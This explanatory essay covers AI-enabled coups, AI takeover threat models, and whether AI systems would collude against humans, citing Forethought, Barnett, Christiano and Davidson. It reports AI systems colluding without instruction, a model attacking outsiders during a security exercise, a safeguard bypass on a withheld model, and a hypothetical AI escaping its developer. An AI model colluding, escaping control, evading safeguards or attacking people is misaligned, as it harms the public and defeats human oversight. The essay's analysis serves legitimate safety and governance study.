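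Seizing power does not require robots. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and elected leaders have gradually removed the checks on their power, as in Venezuela. A leader with sole use of a superhuman political strategist would find either route easier. But the AI-enabled scenarios all depend on systems far beyond those that existed when Forethought published the report, and most of the military ones also require armies to deploy weapons that can fully replace soldiers.

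### Ten officials or two

An invented example shows why replacing people matters so much. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs ten officials to help overturn the result, and any one of them can stop the plan by refusing. Each has a 50% chance of agreeing, whatever the others do, so the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. If AI that always obeys the president can do the work of eight of them, the president needs only two people to agree. The plan's chance of success rises to 25%, which is 256 times as high, even though neither person is more willing to help than before.

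The effect is even larger where officials are more loyal to the law. If each would agree only one time in ten, the chance that everyone needed agrees rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred. Established democracies, where coups are very rare, therefore have the most protection to lose.

Real officials, however, don't decide independently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's explanation of military coups in the book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. Or they call the senior officers to a meeting, tell them everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each officer concludes that the others support the coup. A tenth of the army can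 be enough if the rest are too unsure of one another to resist.

| How the officials decide | Chance if the president needs ten | Chance if the president needs two |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each agreeing half the time | 0.1% | 25% |
| Independently, each agreeing one time in ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| One time in ten, all think the coup has won and join; otherwise independently, each agreeing half the time | 10% | 33% |
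| Always as a crowd, which joins half the time | 50% | 50% |

If there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone thinks the coup has already won, AI makes success about three times as likely, rather than 256 times. If officials always act together, replacing eight of them doesn't change the odds, because ten people who all make the same choice are no more of an obstacle than two. The example also assumes the president needs all ten. If any three were enough, the plan would succeed about 95% of the time without AI.

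AI systems would probably be even less independent of each other than officials are. Suppose developers train the AI to refuse illegal orders. Eight copies of one model will usually all obey or all refuse, so the president effectively needs one agreement instead of eight. To give as much protection as eight independent officials who would each obey half the time, the model would have to refuse at least 255 times out of 256. The president could also reword the order and try again, which is much riskier with a human official, who might call a journalist. But developers can test a model, unlike a general, on thousands of illegal orders before an army uses it.

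AI could also help a new regime survive. Davidson described on the AXRP podcast how a military government in Ghana handed power back to a more democratic one after dissatisfaction spread through society. The country could not function well without the dissatisfied people. A regime with enough capable AI might not need them.

### Coups, takeovers and safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see a close parallel between an AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover. Both start when people build superhuman AI. In a takeover, a misaligned AI seizes power for itself, while in a coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it. The motive is much better documented for coups, because many people throughout history have wanted power for its own sake, while the incidents of 2026 gave little sign that AI systems do.

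Some safeguards would work against both, such as searching models for hidden goals and monitoring what AI does inside the companies that build it. Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguard against coups:

- Rules for AI: models should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.
- Enforcement: companies should have outsiders audit their models, log how staff use them, and build security that works even against their own chief executives.
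- Other people with power: governments should buy military AI from several developers, legislators from all major parties should know what companies' internal models can do, and a country should not merge its AI projects into one unless other dangers require it.

The rule about following the law is hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most, because a president and a court may disagree about what the law is. If AI always deferred to the court, the judges could stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, and AI would need similar judgement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have no firm answer beyond testing models on a huge number of strange cases.

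A leader who is already powerful might remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, can't be removed without another party's consent, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This is more reassuring about an executive who is gradually tempted than about a president who has been planning a coup for years. Such a president could even cite the fear of coups to justify putting allies in charge of the AI companies.

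### Machines that replace workers

People can also lose power to the owners of AI without a coup. Workers have influence over an employer because the employer needs them, much as officials have influence over a president. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that whether workers keep this influence depends on what kind of AI people build. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human, and Brynjolfsson thinks too many researchers and companies are still trying to build machines that imitate people.

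AI that augments workers lets them do things they could not do before, so they remain necessary and can insist on a share of the gains. AI that automates their existing work lets employers replace them. People in a fully automated economy could still receive a share of its wealth, but they would lack the bargaining power to stop someone from changing that arrangement, and would have no way to regain it.

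Part of that power comes from what workers know. Nobody can buy the knowledge in a worker's head, so a company that needs the knowledge of a thousand people has to deal with all of them. Once that knowledge is in a model, one owner can hold all of it.

Brynjolfsson points out that most technology of the past two centuries augmented people. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820. He also thinks automation creates less value than augmentation in the long run. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and cheap pots, but they would still have treated the sick by bloodletting. Managers choose automation anyway because replacing a worker with a machine is easier than redesigning a business, and because the harm to a laid-off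 worker's town does not appear in the company's accounts.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue in *How AI Fails Us* that the leading AI companies' goal of building autonomous machines that outperform people puts money and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They estimate that this was roughly as much capital per employee as the Soviet Union's central planning agency directed in 1975. They would rather fund technology that helps people cooperate, such as Wikipedia or Taiwan's online tools for democratic debate.

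They support the economic part of their argument with American data. Between 1947 and 1987, technology created new tasks for workers about as fast as it took over old ones, and labour's share of income stayed steady. Over the next 30 years, technology took over tasks faster and created fewer new ones, and labour's share fell. This is good evidence that the direction of technology affects who gains from it. But most of the fall happened before companies used anything like today's AI, so these data are a poor guide to how large AI's effect will be.

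It is also hard to promote augmentation without promoting automation. The same software can do either, as in Schneier's example of the doctors' practice. Brynjolfsson took comfort from a study of 950 occupations, which found none where machine learning could do every task. But workers are safe only while AI can't learn the remaining tasks, including any new ones it helps to create.

### When anyone could destroy a city

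In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turning the idea into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make a bomb. Szilard could not have kept the idea secret for long, because other physicists would have had it too. Governments could not have collected all the glass. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities for revenge, for money or out of curiosity.

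Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, the world can't reliably solve conflicts between states, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

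One capable person who is willing can destroy a city, whereas the president fails if one necessary person refuses. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the punishment. At exactly one in a million, if 1,000 people could make the weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1%. With a million people it is 63%, and with ten million it is almost certain. Persuading half of the willing people to change their minds would still leave a 99% chance among ten million.

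Concern about who holds AI capability is the basis of the case against releasing the most dangerous capabilities openly. AI could turn a weapon that only experts can make into one that almost anyone can. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model if it discovers a mistake. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone with suitable computers can run it privately and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer can't take back the published copies, so a mistaken release is permanent. The argument applies only to capabilities that could do enormous damage, so anyone could still publish most models.

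Bostrom suggests slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though this would not be enough if destruction stayed easier than defence. He also describes a much harsher remedy, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag that constantly sends video and sound to AI systems that monitor for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

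Many readers took this as a recommendation. In a discussion of the essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one commenter replied that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently terrible invention exists, such as one that lets a single person start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. But a surveillance system would take years to build, and the warning might come only days or hours before an attack, so a government would have to build the system in advance, and a president planning a coup could then use it.

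### Defence without a protector

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tries to avoid both mass destruction and permanent rule by whoever promises to prevent it. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that don't need a central authority. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

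His example is a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring gives early warning, pocket devices detect the virus in a room's air, and filters remove much of it. Any modern hospital can make a vaccine from published instructions. Most people wear a mask if their device beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to shrink the outbreak. Nobody has to track the whole population or decide who may study biology.

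Buterin is as critical of spreading technology carelessly as of controlling it centrally. If attack is easier than defence, giving everyone the same tools leads either to catastrophe or to someone who offers protection and then stays in charge. Under central control, the authority may itself be wrong or dangerous. He cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid was airborne. AI safety laws also usually exempt armies, although he considers armies the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligent AI.

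The objection he finds most persuasive is that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build these defences. In reply, he suggests making users of AI, and to some extent its developers, liable for the harm it does. He would also consider making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security.

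If that were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would work only if three international bodies gave their approval every week, and the bodies could not approve some chips and block others. This would prevent favouritism, but any one of the three could stop advanced AI everywhere, which is a form of the central control he otherwise strongly opposes.

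Buterin's approach depends on whether a good defence can be built. Clean air works against many diseases at once, and the same AI that finds a software flaw can help to fix it. Bostrom suspects that no technology may ever protect a city from a nuclear bomb. Restricting access may be the only defence against dangers of that kind.

The case for open-weight models is partly separate from this dispute. Outside researchers can inspect them, and no company or government can suddenly cut off access, as happened to users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They also make it harder for a small group to have capabilities that nobody else has. For this reason Forethought would, wherever possible, publish AI that is good at strategy and general office work, since it sees little risk of catastrophe from doing so. But users of a published model would still be unequal, because someone with a million chips can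 run far more copies than someone with one, and can run each copy for longer on a problem.

### Three tests in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. A small group of technology companies got access so that they could repair widely used programs first. Forethought similarly recommends giving hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems. But it also wants several independent parties to oversee their use, and in April Anthropic alone chose who would be protected.

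The choice had commercial effects too. In the Financial Times commentary *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, Waters points out that a software company with access could tell customers its products were "Mythos-vetted", while its rivals could not. Bruce Schneier told him that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve everyone anyway. Anthropic also gave participants $100 million in credits, which is some evidence against profiteering. Waters concludes that outsiders can't tell how much of the restriction was due to caution and how much to self-interest.

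Within ten days, Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public. Romero (2026), in *Why You Can’t Trust Anthropic Anymore*, notes that Mythos beat it on all 11 benchmarks on which Anthropic compared the two, and calls this the start of a "non-democratic era" of AI. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, accuses the company of refusing openness and competition. They describe the situation fairly, since Anthropic's partners had a better model than the public did. But this does not show that the public would have been safer if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, because attackers would have received it on the same day as the people repairing the software.

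Choosing users carefully did not prevent accidents either. The UK AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy a user as a company could choose, yet Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during one of the institute's exercises.

In June the American government showed that it could overrule a company's decision about access when it barred foreigners from using Fable 5. *Kayfable* (Romero, 2026) summarises press reports of what led to the order. Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, passed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Two days after Fable 5's release, the chief executive of Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, told the government about a way round this protection. Officials reportedly pressed Anthropic to fix the model or shut it down. Anthropic refused, apparently because it considered the problem minor and already known, and the government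 then issued its order under export controls.

If the danger was real, it was useful that somebody could act within days. But the government acted on a warning from a competitor, and outsiders had no chance to examine the evidence first. The power to withdraw a model from foreigners could also help a government reserve the best AI for itself. These reports support Forethought's prediction that governments and companies would restrict access on security grounds as AI became more capable, though they don't suggest that anyone was planning a coup.

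Its other prediction, that one project might pull far ahead, has not come true yet. Waters reports that OpenAI released a model similar to Mythos to a limited number of customers within about a week. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that restrictions delay access by only a few months, unless the developers of open models also withhold the capability.

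Those months may be enough for a large software company to repair its products, but they are much less likely to be enough for a hospital or water company with old equipment. Anthropic said that defending the world's infrastructure might take years. A lead of a few months is also long enough to matter in a coup, because open models can't stop a leader who has better AI and acts before they catch up.

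### Several holders

In practice, the choice is therefore usually how many people, and which ones, should have a particular capability. Forethought gives a different answer for each kind of capability.

| Capability | Who should have it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing weapons | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it | Terrorists or rival states could use it |
| Hacking | First those who protect critical systems, then more people | Defenders need time to repair flaws |
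| AI research | Company employees and outside auditors | Someone has to be able to detect secret loyalties |
| Strategy and general office work | The public, where possible | Sole access would give one group a political advantage |

Each additional holder of a model increases the risk of theft, even when all the holders are honest, because it gives thieves another place to steal the model from. If each holder has a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 10% with ten holders and almost 40% with fifty.

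The number of holders of AI capability also matters less than whether they can refuse each other. Fifty agencies that take orders from one president would act together. A company, a legislature with members from several parties and an allied government would be a better check on that president, and there would be only three copies of the AI to guard.

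## Whether AI systems would act as one side against humans

The "humans versus machines" framing in effect treats AI as one party. A single superintelligence far ahead of everything else might defeat humanity alone. But if many systems have similar abilities, a takeover would need enough of them to cooperate and the others not to interfere. If a company, a legislature and an allied government each have powerful AI, they can check one another only as long as their AI systems don't join forces.

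### Barnett's objection

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that AI systems will form a single side. Competing developers train their own models and adapt them to different tasks, so he expects these systems to have different goals. Even copies of one model might disagree if each cared mainly about its own fate. A conflict could divide the parties in many ways, and Barnett sees no strong reason to expect all the humans on one side and all the machines on the other. He thinks a future conflict is more likely to set some AIs and humans against other AIs and humans.

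The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other". As *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs it, part of his complaint is that these people fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to do things like murder everyone.

In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett wrote that he instead expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might become much cleverer than everyone else but would probably work within existing institutions rather than overthrow the government. The comparison is only partly reassuring because engineered people, unlike AIs, would grow up in human families and could not copy themselves a million times.

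Barnett also points out that one person, company or country rarely holds more than 80% of the wealth or power in its field. A commenter asked why he had left out biological species, among which humans hold nearly all the power. Neither comparison can settle the argument, because which one is better depends on whether advanced AI would be more like a new company or a new species.

He expects some AIs eventually to coordinate much better than people can, but he thinks this ability will grow gradually and will be only modestly above human level when people hand over control. In his view, people would therefore see the danger growing and could pull back. The commenter who raised the comparison with species doubted that people would pull back, because governments have known about climate change and ransomware for years without stopping either.

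### When war pays

Barnett also objects that even AIs that could win a war would usually do better under a system of law and trade, because wars destroy resources and the side that starts one may lose.

Suppose AI systems and humans are competing for resources worth 100, and the AI systems have an 80% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of that value. If the two sides fight, the AI systems can expect 64, which is 80% of the remaining 80, and humans can expect 16. Any peaceful division that gives the AI systems between 64 and 84 is better for both sides than war, even if they have nothing in common.

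*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this kind of bargaining model to AI with broadly human abilities and argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely in this case. One is poor information, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If the AI systems in the example think they have a 95% chance of winning, they will demand at least 76. If humans think the AI systems have only a 60% chance, they will give up at most 68, so no division satisfies both.

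The other cause is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal when power is shifting quickly. One of Barnett's commenters thought misaligned AIs might have only a temporary advantage, since people could soon use powerful AI to make rapid progress on alignment. Suppose the AI systems expect their chance of winning to fall from 80% to 20% within a year. By then humans would have no reason to leave them more than 36. Fighting now is worth 64 to the AI systems, so to accept a deal they would need a promise that humans couldn't later break.

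The gains from peace also depend on how destructive a war would be. The commenter who compared AI to a biological species suggested that the losses from a war on Earth might be negligible for an AI able to build on an astronomical scale. If war destroyed only 1 of the 100, the range of acceptable divisions would shrink to between 79.2 and 80.2, and a slight misjudgement by either side could prevent a deal.

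A deal could still leave humans with little. In the original example, they keep between 16 and 36 of the 100. Barnett accepts that people might become relatively powerless while keeping their property and perhaps growing rich. That would avoid a takeover, but people would depend on the strongest party to respect the law, and strong parties have often taken what they wanted.

### Poor institutions as the main problem

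Barnett therefore thinks the main problem is whether institutions can manage the transition to a world that AI largely runs. He wants laws that can change without collapsing, rules predictable enough for people and AIs to make long-term plans, and incentives that reward trade. Alignment still matters in this framing, but he expects how much effort developers put into it to depend mostly on their incentives.

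Barnett's historical example is China under the Qing dynasty, which began trying to industrialise in 1861. He argues that its inflexible institutions only delayed industrialisation and left the country open to foreign domination. In his view, even a dynasty that cared mostly about preserving the monarchy would have done better to industrialise. He thinks that constraining or delaying AI could similarly postpone the inevitable without much benefit, although he considers such efforts compatible with better institutions.

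In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms because an AI that can openly pursue its goals has less reason to deceive people or escape. He contrasts this with "AI control", research on preventing possibly misaligned systems from gaining independence. He admits that letting AIs own their labour might slow economic growth.

Giving AIs legal rights could also create a new conflict. If AIs could own property but not vote, and gained more than 95% of all capital within a few years, governments would be tempted to tax or seize it. Giving AIs votes would be difficult, because one vote per person makes little sense for voters who can copy themselves. Trade does not guarantee peace either. Europe expanded its trade with Russia partly in the hope of preventing war, and Russia still invaded Ukraine.

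One reader thought Barnett's framing still led to the familiar conclusion that the world should pause AI to gain time, because institutions are very hard to improve and may still be in a race with AI capabilities. This is a fair objection to his advice, but not to his claim about which side AIs would take.

Barnett and a commenter also disagreed about how to classify an AI that escapes from OpenAI and allies itself with North Korea. The commenter blamed misalignment, because the AI's creators had not wanted it to leave. Barnett replied that this AI would be aligned with North Korea, and that conflict between parties with different values is a political problem. The example supports both framings, because better alignment by OpenAI could have prevented the escape and a settlement with North Korea could have removed the AI's ally.

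### Copies, resemblance and deals

AI systems are less likely to have different goals if they are copies of only a few models. Rodriguez quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as imagining one to five companies that each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs. The millions of copies would then have at most 15 sets of values, and Kokotajlo concludes that about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything".

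The commenter who gave Barnett the most detailed reply thought that a company's AIs might all come from one main training run and share the values it produced. The origins of any two AIs would also be much more alike than those of an AI and a human. However, AIs with the same values can still be rivals, as two copies would be if each wanted power for itself.

AIs might also find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares them to two friends who need an alibi. If the friends know each other well enough, each can guess the other's story without discussing it. Superintelligences might predict one another even better, and humans could not take part because they couldn't follow the reasoning. This argument depends on the systems understanding each other extremely well, much better than today's agents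 need to in order to share a task.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that it would be odd to expect AIs to cooperate with people but not with each other, since developers already train them to coordinate on programming projects too large for one agent. But the same training could help AIs work with humans, so their skill at teamwork doesn't determine whom they will join.

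In a separate discussion, a more hopeful participant asked why misaligned AIs would make deals only with each other. A single AI that sided with humans could expose the rest. Humans can offer contracts that courts will enforce, while conspirators who plan to break the law have less reason to trust each other's promises. An AI with modest wants might side with humans in return for a small share of future resources.

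The chance that at least one AI informs on a conspiracy depends on how alike the AIs are. If ten conspirators each have a 10% chance of informing, independently of the others, that chance is about 65%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, it is only 10%.

The sceptic in that discussion gave less than even odds that people would make generous, credible offers, even if such offers could prevent a takeover. AIs might also arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after a takeover, which would make promises less important. If one AI accused another, people might not understand the evidence well enough to know which to believe.

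### The probabilities

Barnett's most detailed commenter gave a 10–20% chance that, before humans become completely obsolete, AIs will be seriously misaligned, scheme in pursuit of long-term goals and present a basically unified front, at least within a single laboratory. Barnett divided the claim into parts and gave rough estimates for the world's most powerful AIs.

| Claim | Barnett's estimate |
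|---|---|
| They reliably act to ruin the world in the near or medium term | 5% |
| They would destroy most of what Barnett cares about if they had godlike power | 50% |
| They pursue long-term goals strategically, in ways that lead to scheming | 65% |
| The most powerful AIs in the world present a unified front | 15% |
| The most powerful AIs within the leading laboratory do so | 25% |
| All parts together, on the strictest reading | 3% |
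| All parts together, on a fairly generous reading | 20% |

If the parts were independent, their combined probability would be about 0.5% on the strictest reading and about 8% on the generous one with a single laboratory. Barnett's totals are higher, which makes sense if the parts tend to occur together. His 20% is at the top of the commenter's range, so much of their apparent disagreement comes from using "misaligned" and "unified" in different senses. He also uses "scheming" broadly, to include people's ordinary habit of not telling others everything they would do with unlimited power.

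Barnett estimated the chance of a takeover separately from these figures, at about 10% over the next 50 years. The commenter thought AIs acting as a unified front might account for about half of the misalignment risk before humans become obsolete. By that estimate, about half of that risk would remain even if AIs did not unite.

### Divided opponents can still win

In 1521 Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital with a small Spanish force and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The Spaniards were also divided, and a year earlier Cortés had fought a rival Spanish expedition sent to arrest him. Spain ended up ruling both the Aztecs and the local peoples who had helped defeat them.

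*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses game theory to explain why groups facing a common threat benefit from uniting, and why the threat benefits from dividing them. The paper's example is the infighting between people who prioritise AI's present harms and those who prioritise its future ones.

A conflict with humans and AIs on both sides could still end badly for humans in general. A misaligned AI might help one country defeat another and then end up more powerful than the country it helped. Human wars have occasionally benefited some animals without giving animals much influence over the world. But rivalry between AIs could also help people, especially if it began early enough for people to react before one AI dominated the others.

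### Do AI systems favour one another?

The most direct evidence of favouritism comes from experiments modelled on studies of job discrimination. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to recommend one of two products based on their advertisements. Both advertisements described the same product, but a person had written one and a model the other. The researchers ran the same test with abstracts of scientific papers. They didn't tell the models who had written each text, and they showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to choose whichever came first.

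The version published in 2025 covers 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. Five models wrote the descriptions and also chose between them. Żatuchin (2026) reports in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* that the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The result for papers is harder to interpret because human judges in the 2024 version also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time. GPT-4 may have written better ones.

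Żatuchin then used 21,828 of the published choices to test whether models favoured their own writing. On products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

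The models were choosing products for a client, and nothing in the design shows that they wanted to help other AIs, even though their preference extended to rival companies' models. Developers train models on similar text, which could easily give them similar tastes. A person who uses a model to write an advertisement gets the same advantage, so Laurito and colleagues warn that access to AI could become a "tax" on taking part in the market. The divide would then be between people with AI and people without it, as Barnett expects, at least while people can use the best models.

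Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which four models answered questions using two passages, one written by a model and one retrieved from elsewhere. Models favoured their own passages by about 15 points, and apparently favoured passages from closely related models too. If this were loyalty, it would suggest several blocs of AIs rather than one. However, a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so the model may have favoured it for that reason rather than because it wrote it.

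Models also seem to favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary models predicted by about 10%. A model that overrates careers in AI could mislead a student, but this bias is weak evidence about whether the model would help another AI against a human.

### Do they collude?

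There is stronger evidence that AI agents cooperate in ways nobody requested. The agents that Pierucci and colleagues describe colluded without instructions, but their collusion set sellers against customers, as human cartels do. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had offered them, but all were trying to finish their assigned task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that unsanctioned coordination among today's models could enable a later takeover even if most of them do not plan far ahead.

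These cases show that AIs can cooperate across separate runs and against the interests of some humans, but not that AIs with conflicting goals would unite against humans in general. A better test would give agents from competing developers opposing tasks and let each choose between helping the other agents and reporting them to its operator.

Barnett's position would be much weaker if AI agents repeatedly protected each other even when this interfered with their own tasks, and kept doing so when people offered them something they wanted in return for informing. It would also be weaker if nearly all of the world's most capable agents came from two or three training runs. People who expect AI systems to unite against humans should become less confident if AI monitors reliably reported misconduct by copies of themselves, or if misaligned systems accepted deals with humans and kept them after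 gaining the power to break them. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence if the systems knew they were being tested.

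## Whether AI that obeys its owners would remove the danger

AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted would not unite against humans unless their owners told them to. It is less clear whether such obedience would prevent the harms that critics of the rivalry framing fear from competition and gradual disempowerment. These may be mostly side effects of the technical problem of making AI obedient, or they could do great harm even after researchers had solved it.

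### Christiano and Critch on the automated firm

Paul Christiano addressed this question in 2021 in comments on Andrew Critch's post about the Production Web, a story in which automated companies trade with each other until humanity dies out. He accepted that competition would force companies to automate, produce efficiently and reinvest most of their earnings. But he argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders could do all this and still spend the proceeds on what they wanted. He asked at what point such a company would act against its shareholders' interests. If food or oxygen were running out, he expected its AI to work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

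Critch answered with the example of a company run by an automated chief executive. At first it meets the board of directors regularly, and the directors correct it when it misreads their wishes. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the directors tell it to act without them. It warns that it will then follow their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but they never reach a deal. Each AI follows its instructions, yet the companies together produce an outcome that no owner wanted.

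Christiano considered this chief executive misaligned. An AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of what alignment researchers try to prevent. Critch was willing to call the chief executive misaligned but preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because small errors accumulate. A system that gets 99.99% of its decisions right will still make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions.

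Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it would cost a company or country to look after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to the rate of reinvestment, the share falls by slightly less than a third.) Either way, the owner would be thousands of times richer than before. Critch agreed that supporting humans would be cheap in the long run, but thought that ruthless groups could gain an early lead and force others to copy them. Christiano asked why such groups would beat people who cared about human welfare and invested just as heavily, and Critch's answers did not convince him.

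Another commenter thought honest, obedient AI would remove most of the risk. The commenter expected governments to step in, because honest AI advisers would warn leaders that the race was about to kill them too. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that such a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

The exchange narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. Rohin Shah suggested that the story needs both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed, but he and Christiano still differed about where new researchers should work. Critch favoured work on cooperation, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to work on alignment. They also left open how reliable an AI has to be before companies will use it.

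Christiano's argument about the ending is stronger than Critch's, since an AI that served its shareholders would be very unlikely to let them suffocate. But he relies on a demanding kind of alignment, in which the AI keeps track of what its owners really want even after they have told it to stop asking. An AI that only followed instructions would fit Critch's story quite well.

### Davidson and Kulveit on gradual disempowerment

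Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, makes a similar objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. He finds it much less plausible that everyone would lose power.

Davidson thinks people would have several ways to steer events. Human owners of the machines would receive the income that once went to workers, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, voters could have the government tax those wages at more than 50% and share out the money. Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders of a coming disaster. Few countries and companies lead in AI, so an agreement might require only dozens of people. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of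 the AI companies would all lose power if they had such advisers. He guesses that if researchers solved alignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Jan Kulveit replied that "aligned" does not specify whose wishes an AI follows. If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without any misalignment. He would accept Davidson's conclusion if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Whom the AI serves matters most in government. AI that served the American state as an institution could leave officials rubber-stamping decisions, while AI that served the president personally could turn the republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and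 change the AI's goals. Kulveit answered, in part, that even now people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it.

Kulveit doubts that ownership would protect people either. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Early kings could decide how to spend the money, but today's king has almost no say in it. Another commenter objected that kings did not give up their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after fighting a war against Parliament, and James II was deposed. The history shows that formal owners can lose control of what they own, but it is poor evidence that this happens without conflict.

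Property also depends on a state to enforce it. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. A commenter answering for Kulveit replied that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

In the original post, Davidson had already tried to make the strongest case against his own view. Companies might know how to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and governments might want AI that justified their part in the race. Nobody would then hear the warnings his argument relies on. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the scenario unlikely, because employees would want the truth and companies could use honest models internally. The finding that users approved more of conversations that might distort their judgement makes the scenario somewhat more believable.

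Davidson's argument is strongest for the few dozen people at the top. He accepts that everyone else could lose most of their influence, because states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they did not need. So even if he is right, most people could still be disempowered.

### Three meanings of alignment

Much of the disagreement comes from using "aligned" in three senses. In the first, an AI does what its operator tells it to do, whether or not it shares the operator's values. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* counts the problem as solved even if people only control their superintelligent systems and get the work they want from them. In the second, an AI serves its user's lasting interests, which includes giving advice the user does not want to hear. In the third, it serves humanity, giving weight to everyone its actions affect.

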